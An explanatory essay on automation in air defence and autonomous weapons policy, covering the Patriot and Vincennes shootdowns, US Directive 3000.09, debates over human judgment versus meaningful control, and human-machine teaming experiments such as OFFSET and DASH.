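The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. Its public summary gives no decision times for the F/A-18 or the F-16 and says there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it does identify some general failings. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The "largely automatic" way of operating Patriot, which would suit a heavy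 missile attack, did not suit this war.

In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. US batteries fired on only 11 targets in the whole campaign, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The two shootdowns therefore mean that nearly one in five of those targets was friendly, although they come to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. Almost none of the objects in the sky over Iraq and Kuwait were missiles, so even rare software mistakes could make up a large share of the alarms, and crews had less reason to trust a missile symbol than if most of the objects had been missiles.

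### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the operators' difficulty twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and do the hardest part, which is taking over when something abnormal happens. Yet people lose skills they do not use, and they are bad at watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge cited research that found even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on such a display for much more than half an hour.

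Patriot crews had to stay vigilant for weeks. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence branch, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked how to make people vigilant at the right minute, and the Army Research Laboratory sent a team that included Hawley to find out.

The team traced the trouble to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could, which left operators to monitor the software and override its mistakes. Trainers then drilled crews in set responses, although overriding a mistake requires an operator to recognise when a situation does not fit the drill. Patriot units also changed personnel constantly, although research suggested that an operator needed several years of full-time work to become competent. Many Patriot operators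 had probably never had the chance to acquire the skills that Bainbridge had worried operators would lose.

Operators had also learned to trust Patriot. Hawley argues that the system's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent. He says he warned against the automatic mode in 1992 without effect, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the Army's own board, which had less reason to agree with him, criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Laboratory studies have found the same automation bias.

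The 2024 article *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the armed forces buy and write software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the machine. Vigilance would not have helped those crews. The article blames a gap between the Army's users and the software contractors, which is similar to Hawley's account of designers who gave little thought to operators. But the article's explanation calls for better software, while Hawley's calls for more expert crews.

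### What changed afterwards

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the Vincennes inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the Aegis displays and to test operators psychologically for combat. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. He also wanted the Navy to consider making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft, and to train crews against drones that flew like airliners. With these changes, crews would have needed to rely less on what a colleague shouted across the room.

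After 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to make it possible. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted from the standby procedure, without the risk that an order to get ready would fire a missile.

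Training changed less, although requiring an operator's explicit consent does little good if the operator cannot tell a doubtful track from a sound one. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school ran a demonstration course in which experienced operators coached crews through repeated, deliberate practice, with good results. Units could afterwards get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Several years later, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, still found that Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

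### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and her co-authors use the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its habits. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, even with the automatic settings on, and taught them that equipment could fail. They conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured human ones, and that either preference can end in disaster.

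The comparison fits the broad outline of the accidents, but it is weaker evidence about culture than it appears. The Navy training manual quoted in it dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so some of its caution may be a response to the shooting. The crews also faced different problems. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute and a screen indicating that they were under attack, while the Vincennes crew had seven minutes and data that, on the whole, indicated an airliner. The captain of the Sides served in the same Navy as the Vincennes crew, yet he read the situation correctly.

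It is also doubtful that the Vincennes crew were biased against Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe stated that it could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised that it could. It displayed an altitude and a transponder code, which the crew had to interpret. They first erred by trusting an IFF reading that belonged to something else, and later by trusting each other.

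Training and command culture therefore explain a good deal about the Tornado shootdown. The Royal Air Force board named training as a factor, and a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. Training and culture explain less about the Vincennes shootdown, where the gunboats, the displays and the fear of an attack all pushed the crew towards firing. Three shootdowns are too few to separate the effect of culture from the other differences between them.

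### The case for automatic fire

None of the inquiries recommended giving up automation, and the case for keeping it is strong. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successful interceptions and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Hawley, despite his doubts, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and fast for a person to control directly.

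Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors. US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers and his crew had the Stark in mind a year later.

The argument is strongest for a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The crew in the example at the start of this section had 27 seconds. If they take five seconds to consider and approve each shot, they can fire at five missiles, and a sixth that arrives at the same time will get through. Software has no such limit, although the defenders may still run out of interceptors. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, and US policy later exempted many defences of this kind from senior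 review.

One compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require a person's consent for anything that might be an aircraft. This preserves speed where the crew needs it most, but relies on the software to tell the two apart. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries were in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles, and their software had classified the fighter as one.

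## The first US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012

The US Navy has had Phalanx, a gun that can choose its own targets, since 1980, but the Department of Defense had no public policy on such weapons until 21 November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09. No other country had announced a policy on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and requires designers to allow for human judgment in all of them.

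### Why the department wanted a policy

U.S. Air Force planners had asked for decisions on the matter three years earlier, in the *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009, which set out how drones might develop up to 2047. They expected computers to cut the OODA loop to micro- or nanoseconds and turn it into a "perceive and act" vector. In Boyd's terms, software would take over orientation and decision. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions.

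The planners believed political and military leaders first had to decide whether drones should be allowed to kill, in what circumstances, and who would answer for mistakes. The planners wanted these decisions made soon, before the technology developed without that guidance. If leaders approved, commanders would adjust a drone's autonomy for each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement, and the people monitoring it could override it instantly.

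Other advisers thought the services were using too little autonomy. The Defense Science Board, the panel that had reviewed the Patriot shootdowns, finished *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) four months before the directive. The report described drones rushed to war zones and crews who often learned to use them in combat. Operators did not trust the software to work as intended, and some military leaders imagined computers acting without control. The board also wanted the department to stop using its scales of "levels of autonomy", because one drone can operate at several levels at once.

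Developers were probably confused, because no department-wide rule either allowed or forbade weapons that picked their own targets. A working group reviewed how the department had used autonomy and how it might use it in future, according to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for talks at the United Nations. Paul Scharre led the group, according to the introductory note to Scharre (2023), his commentary on the later text.

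Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The department could hardly have written the directive in two days, although it looked like a reply to the report.

### Three categories, tried on real weapons

The Department of Defense defined an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into enemy radars, fits this definition. Gregory Allen explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) that it circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for signals that match a stored library of radar types. The Harpy selects which radar to attack within the region the operator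 has chosen. This requires only ordinary software, so a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun is one example. A person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats to handle (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

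This definition depends on what the design allows an operator to do, which may be more than the operator can manage in the time available. Patriot in automatic mode meets it because operators can abort a missile in flight, but in 2003 nobody aborted the one that destroyed the F/A-18. Human Rights Watch uses a stricter test, which counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

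A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are a less obvious member of this category. Suppose a crew fires one at an enemy ship beyond the horizon. The missile flies to the ship's expected location, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds in the area the seeker can cover, which the directive calls the "acquisition basket". It may be unable to tell the crew's chosen ship from another one. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the crew follow procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen ship is in the basket. With the same missile, those procedures may work well in open ocean but badly in a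 crowded strait.

The directive also forbids semi-autonomous weapons on drones from picking new targets by themselves if the radio link fails, though they may attack a target that an authorised operator has already selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, fit this rule. According to Just Security, operators piloted the drone until its final dive, when it could pursue the selected target without a link.

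### The tanks that scatter

The 2012 glossary does not explain "specific target group", the hardest phrase to interpret in these definitions. Human Rights Watch paraphrased it in 2013 as "types of targets", which would be far broader. If choosing a type were enough, the Harpy would count as semi-autonomous when an operator chose "enemy radars", and hardly any weapons would count as autonomous. The 2023 text rules out this reading fairly clearly by giving examples such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but it does not specify how cohesive the group must be.

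Just Security tests the phrase with the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the operator has still selected those tanks.

There is a good argument that the operator has selected the targets. The operator chose certain vehicles, and they are still the same vehicles after they drive into a wood. If a reconnaissance drone has tracked each one continuously and passed its position to the swarm, the swarm will attack exactly the vehicles the operator chose.

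Without that tracking, the argument fails. A tank moving at 36 km an hour can travel 12 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres. The drones would have to search for objects that look like tanks, and might find some from a different unit. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes between striking a target group that the operator intended to hit and engaging targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. A swarm that searches again may well be doing the latter, in which case it would be acting as an autonomous weapon even though nobody had changed its software.

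The directive partly addresses this problem. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more human input. (The 2023 text adds limits on area.) A drone that cannot match a tank to the original formation could therefore request input from its operator or abandon the attack. Some tanks will escape as a result, especially if the enemy is jamming the radio link.

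Even with perfect tracking, the risk to civilians can change after an attack is approved. A commander may have approved an attack on tanks in an open field, and one of them may now be parked beside an occupied farmhouse. The operator has still selected that tank, but nobody has weighed destroying it against the likely deaths in the house. According to the 2018 US paper, an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after approval, such as when a ceasefire is agreed.

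### What the directive allowed

Many people, including senior officers, have believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. It did neither. It let three kinds of use go through the department's ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons could use lethal or non-lethal force.
- Operator-supervised weapons could defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that were very fast or very large, provided they did not select people as targets.
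- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment.

The directive required senior review of all other systems, so a lethal autonomous weapon was permitted if it passed. Michael Meier, speaking for the US delegation at the United Nations, said the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" such weapons (*U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, 2016).

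Campaigners disagreed about the directive from the start. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium", with possible waivers, a description Lawfare has criticised as a mischaracterisation. Six days after the signing, *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012) read it as presuming that the United States would build and use autonomous weapons. Gubrud's reading was closer to what the text permits, although the directive does not require anyone to build them.

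The mistake persisted in the armed forces for years. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, made a similar remark two months later. Allen pointed out that no such requirement existed. Pelini's error mattered because base defence against drones was among the uses exempt from senior review.

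Human Rights Watch's description held up in one respect, since by 2022, according to Allen, no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through senior review. Allen regards this as proof of how demanding the review was. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, emphasises that many officials wrongly thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. These explanations are compatible, and developers may also have had little worth submitting, given the technology of the time.

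### Appropriate levels of human judgment

As a general standard, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A requirement for a human in the loop would have ruled out the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. The 2018 US paper describes the wording as a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons that make some targeting decisions. Horowitz says his office left "human in the loop" out of the 2023 text on purpose, because the phrase suggests constant supervision that even conventional weapons do not have.

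Meier told the 2016 meeting that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the moment of attack. The United States also argued there that no "one size fits all" standard existed and that "flexible policy standards" were needed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6*. In 2018 the United States explained that the appropriate level of human involvement could vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Less involvement might be more appropriate against incoming missiles, for example.

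On this view, all the human judgment may come before take-off. Horowitz imagines an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. A commander authorises the mission, the aircraft finds the bombers and fires on them, and the commander is accountable for the result.

The directive sets no minimum for how much the commander must know or how recent the information must be, and no maximum for how many weapons one person may supervise. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard. If the operator checks them in turn and each check takes 10 seconds, every weapon goes unwatched for 110 seconds at a time. That gap may be acceptable for guns defending a ship in empty sea but reckless for drones over a town, and the directive gives operators no guidance on where the limit lies. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges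 the department to define appropriate judgment throughout the engagement process and to focus less on what an operator can do after activation.

### Meaningful human control

The main rival standard came from Article 36, a British campaign group, which called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Human Rights Watch (2018) told the United Nations that states and campaigners add a word like "meaningful" to emphasise that the control must not be illusory. Roff and Moyes (2021) acknowledge in *Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase leaves much open, including whether people must control the technology itself or the wider situation in which they use it. The standard also has support inside the US military. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should adopt it for AI.

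The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more exactly in 2018, with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A drone that cannot recognise a surrendering tank crew fails this condition if its commander would want to spare them. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. The officer in charge of the Patriot batteries in 2003 could not have been that person if, as Hawley suspects, he did not know they were in automatic mode.

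Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, so a well-designed autonomous weapon could satisfy both. Remote piloting doesn't guarantee that a weapon meets either. The philosophers are therefore closer to the American position than the campaign slogan suggests. Their conditions are hard to turn into a test, however, because people involved in one strike may have conflicting reasons, and an engineer would need to know whose reasons the weapon should follow.

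The best American argument for "judgment" over "control" is that an operator can have control of a weapon while exercising little or no judgment. The 2018 paper gives the example of an operator who approves every strike by reflex. Conversely, an Air Force safety system does what the pilot wants by taking control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Campaigners can answer that "meaningful" control already excludes reflexive approval. They can also object that the department itself decides what is "appropriate", so an outsider could hardly show that a weapon falls short.

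Human Rights Watch (2020) calls "control" "stronger and broader" than judgment. The best argument for control is that good judgment protects nobody if the person cannot act on it. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that can search for nine hours and cannot be recalled. Three hours later, the commander learns that the enemy has moved a radar next to a hospital. Even excellent judgment can no longer affect the attack.

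Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many guided missiles and all unguided weapons lack. The Washington think tank CNAS likewise argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that people need enough information and time to decide but need not supervise a weapon in real time, and cited cruise missiles. This argument is fair for an artillery shell, which lands near where the crew aimed it a minute or so earlier. It is weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because the commander knows much less at launch about what it will hit. Tight limits on how long and how far such a drone may search would address much of the campaigners' objection, even where jamming rules out a radio link.

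## Human-machine teaming, 2014 to 2025

The 2012 directive required human judgment but did not specify how people and machines should share the work. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, addressed that question with a strategy built on *human-machine teaming*, which means dividing a task so that people and machines each do the part they do better. It was attractive because it seemed to offer a faster OODA loop while leaving the decision to a person.

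### The Third Offset and its centaurs

The United States had twice relied on technology to offset an opponent's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 Russia and China had guided weapons too, and late that year the Pentagon announced a search for a third offset. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes Work's summary that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". He used "collaboration" to mean software that helps a person decide, and "combat teaming" to mean crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together, such as an Apache helicopter whose crew directs a drone.

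Work's favourite evidence came from chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more. In Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), he recounted how two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers to win it. Chess players call a team of humans and computers a centaur, and Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, noted that military writers had begun to speak of "centaur warfighting".

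Officials drew too much from this result. In Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015), Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, described a popular theory that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer could beat any grandmaster and any top computer. Kasparov made the narrower claim that the amateurs' method of working with their computers explained the result. The centaurs' advantage lasted only while chess programs had weaknesses that a person could make up for, and the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

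Work's better argument, which did not depend on chess, was that automated systems rely on old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. He also expected rivals to copy American software but struggle to copy American personnel, and Scharre agreed that training and doctrine were much harder to reproduce. War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War* questioned whether teaming amounted to a strategy. Russia and China can also team people with machines, so any advantage has to come from doing it better.

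### Joint networks and "decision advantage"

Britain adopted the idea in May 2018 with the Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)*, a non-binding concept note that explores ideas for future forces. It examines how AI and robots might develop in war and how Britain could gain an advantage by combining them with people.

The note also loosened an unusual British definition. The ministry had reserved the term "autonomous weapon" for systems capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction". The Harpy, which only matches radar signals to a library, would not have qualified. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in the note and credited pressure from campaigners and a House of Lords committee. Six years later the ministry's concepts centre was still examining how teams of people and machines make decisions when it published Walker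 and Smeddle (2024), *Decision-making*.

In the United States, teaming became part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons. The Air Force's contribution is the Advanced Battle Management System. Officials say these networks will provide *decision advantage*, which means making sound decisions faster than the enemy. The Pentagon's public strategy for the joint network, released in 2022, lists three functions: "sense", "make sense" and "act". It puts decision-making under "act" instead of giving it a separate heading, as Boyd did, although people still make the decisions under the strategy.

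### Dividing the loop into four functions

The term "teaming" does not specify what the human does and what the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, had already offered a more exact way to describe this division. They separated four functions, which correspond roughly to Boyd's steps, and argued that designers could automate each to a different degree.

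| Function | Boyd's step | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Observe | A person points the camera | Software points it and filters the images |
| Analysing information | Orient | A person works out what an object is | Software labels it hostile |
| Selecting a decision | Decide | A person thinks of the options | Software picks one |
| Carrying out the action | Act | A person steers the weapon | The weapon steers itself |

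Automation of the decision function can be rated on a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped to devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, which resembles having a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before it happens automatically, which resembles having a human on the loop. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

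The model helps describe weapons that don't fit well under a single label. A fire-and-forget missile has a low level of automation for selecting a decision and a high level for carrying it out. A targeting program such as Maven can have a high level for gathering and analyzing information while a person still approves each strike. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought that designers could safely automate much of the gathering and analysis if the software was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions in which an error would have serious consequences, unless people had no time to respond.

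Automating one function, however, changes the ones after it. Suppose software sorts 40 radar tracks and marks three as hostile. The operator chooses freely among the three, so the decision function looks entirely human. But if the software has wrongly dismissed one of the other 37, the operator will probably never consider it. Operators also bring their own experience and expectations to the screen, no matter how much analysis the software has done.

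### Hyperwar and flash war

Teaming assumes that the person has time to take part, but Robert Work accepted that this would not always be true. He expected a learning machine to respond to a cyber attack, or to missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound, without waiting for a person.

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, took this much further in *On Hyperwar* (2017), an article for the US Naval Institute. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so responses are nearly instantaneous. The article opens with an imagined swarm attack that cripples an American destroyer before the crew understand what is happening. Allen and Husain argued that a force that waits for people at each step will lose to one that does not, however good its people are. Husain's company sold AI, but the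 argument is serious, because a better plan doesn't help a navy that loses its ships before the plan is ready.

Scharre objected that both sides' machines would react to each other. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. He called the military equivalent a "flash war".

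In a hypothetical case, two navies send uncrewed boats into the same strait. The first navy's boats approach any vessel that tracks them with radar and return fire if fired upon. The second navy's boats fire a warning shot at anything that approaches. Each rule is defensible, and each navy may have tested its own boats thoroughly. If every reaction takes two seconds, the boats go from radar contact to an exchange of fire in about six seconds. A commander who needs a minute to understand the situation would not understand it until well after the shooting had started.

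In 2010 a futures exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Scharre argues that no referee can pause a war. Testing is also harder, because rival navies will not show each other their software. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which gives his argument some support. A single game with human players can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

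The case for machine speed is very strong for shooting down an incoming missile, because delay can mean losing the ship, while an unnecessary shot at empty sky wastes an interceptor. Scharre's objection is strongest for a shot at the vessel or base that launched the missile, because that shot can widen the war and a few minutes' delay is often acceptable. A force could automate missile defense and require a person to decide on strikes against launchers, but that rule would be hard to keep if a launcher was about to fire again.

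### How many machines one operator can run

Teaming was also expected to let one person run many machines. Researchers call the number of robots a person can handle *fan-out*. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, worked out a simple formula for it in the early 2000s. The formula uses *neglect time*, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again.

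fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. While it searches, the operator can attend to six other drones for 15 seconds each, so one operator can handle seven (90 ÷ 15 + 1). If the operator must also judge whether each object a drone finds is a lawful target, and this raises the interaction time to 45 seconds, the number falls to three (90 ÷ 45 + 1).

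The example also shows how fan-out can create pressure to spend less time on judgment. A commander with too few operators can raise the number of drones per operator from three to seven, without buying anything, by cutting the time for each check from 45 seconds to 15. The formula does not account for the decline in the quality of the checks.

The formula is also optimistic, because it holds only if the drones need attention one after another at perfect intervals. If three drones find possible targets at once and each takes 45 seconds, the third waits 90 seconds. A truck travelling at 50 km an hour covers 1.25 km in that time. An operator running the full number of drones has no spare time to catch up.

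Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues later added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. Waiting time is the time vehicles spend in a queue plus the time lost before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. If it averages 15 seconds in the example with three drones, the result falls to 90 ÷ 60 + 1, or 2.5, which in practice means two drones.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of drones one operator can supervise as varying widely with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. In the paper's two studies, 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, one of which vanished, and reported its colour. When the number of drones suddenly rose by eight or more, accuracy tended to fall. When it dropped by only two, people felt some relief,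 but they often rated their workload at least as high as when the previous clip had shown the same smaller number. Online volunteers spotting coloured dots are very different from soldiers supervising drones, but real swarms also shrink and grow as drones crash or arrive, and an operator's capacity may depend on recent changes in swarm size.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the most ambitious field test in a programme called OFFSET. Its last exercise took place in November 2021 at a mock town on the Army's Fort Campbell base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise such a swarm.

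One person at a time controlled the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. The team called this person the swarm commander, although the role was that of an operator. The swarms mixed small drones and ground robots, and the largest had 140 real vehicles plus dozens of simulated ones. The robots had to scout buildings, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies put many of them out of action.

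Nobody could steer 140 vehicles individually, so the team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the operator set off its phases or issued orders such as "surveil this building". Software chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. The fan-out formula helps explain why this worked. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each vehicle can run 100 only if each can operate unattended for 990 seconds. If one 10-second order covers ten vehicles, the operator spends one second per vehicle, and each needs to operate unattended for only 99 seconds.

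Sensors recorded the operators' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) were in overload.

Some periods were more difficult than the average. Distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of one shift, when the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, and about 16 per cent of workload estimates in that period were in overload. The longest unbroken overload came later in the same shift and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the operator was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. Both operators found it hard to pick vehicles one by one when they could not rely on the software to do it. One also said "we were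 flying blind" when describing how they sent orders while position reports were at least half a minute out of date.

There are good reasons not to apply the 3 per cent figure to combat. Only two people served as operators, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017. The headset prevented eye tracking, so the team estimated visual workload using a model of a different task, and the noise meter kept failing. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the communications. Another OFFSET team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), lists five human roles in running its swarm, including one person to plan the mission and another to turn the plan into orders.

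More importantly, the operators hardly had to judge targets. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and software looked up what each tag meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the workload might rise if the system had to recognise real objects and sometimes got them wrong. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and vehicles kept losing contact. The trial therefore shows that one trained person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but not that the same person could decide which of a hundred possible targets to attack.

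### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force tested teaming on the staff work that comes before an attack. It ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, companies and a military team wrote software for one narrow part of battle management, working alongside the officers who would use it.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first DASH sprint. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, went through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then faced similar problems with the new software. They had to work out which actions against an aircraft, vehicle or other object were possible, permissible and desirable.

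The second experiment dealt with choosing a weapon for a known target. In the third, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up whole courses of action, such as an airstrike with its refuelling and jamming support, or a plan to protect a disabled ship.

| Experiment | People alone | Machines | People with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Baseline | Answered more than twice as many problems and gave three times as many valid solutions; errors similar to people's | Decided about seven times as fast; no error rate given |
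| DASH 2, July | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's | No separate figures given |
| DASH 3, September | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best software | No separate figures given |

The gain in speed is too large to dismiss. The quality figures should be read with more caution, especially the 97 per cent. That figure, from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), compares the best of several programs with typical human performance.

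Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems to solve under stress, with about 20 pages to read beforehand and only an hour to work. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best program had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. None of the programs was ready for real use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

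These caveats weaken the claim that software plans better than people, but they have less bearing on whether it would help in a war, where staff would also face unfamiliar problems, too much to read and very little time. The human score of 48 per cent is a reason not to assume that tired staff can reliably check the software's work.

The second experiment showed the kind of mistake a person would have to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he called such errors subtle and said a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure plans were viable.

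The volume of output makes that check difficult. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, about three times as long as the human teams took to write their own three options. In practice, software will have to rank the solutions, and the officer will look at the top few. The software then does much of the selecting as well as the analysis, though a person makes the final choice.

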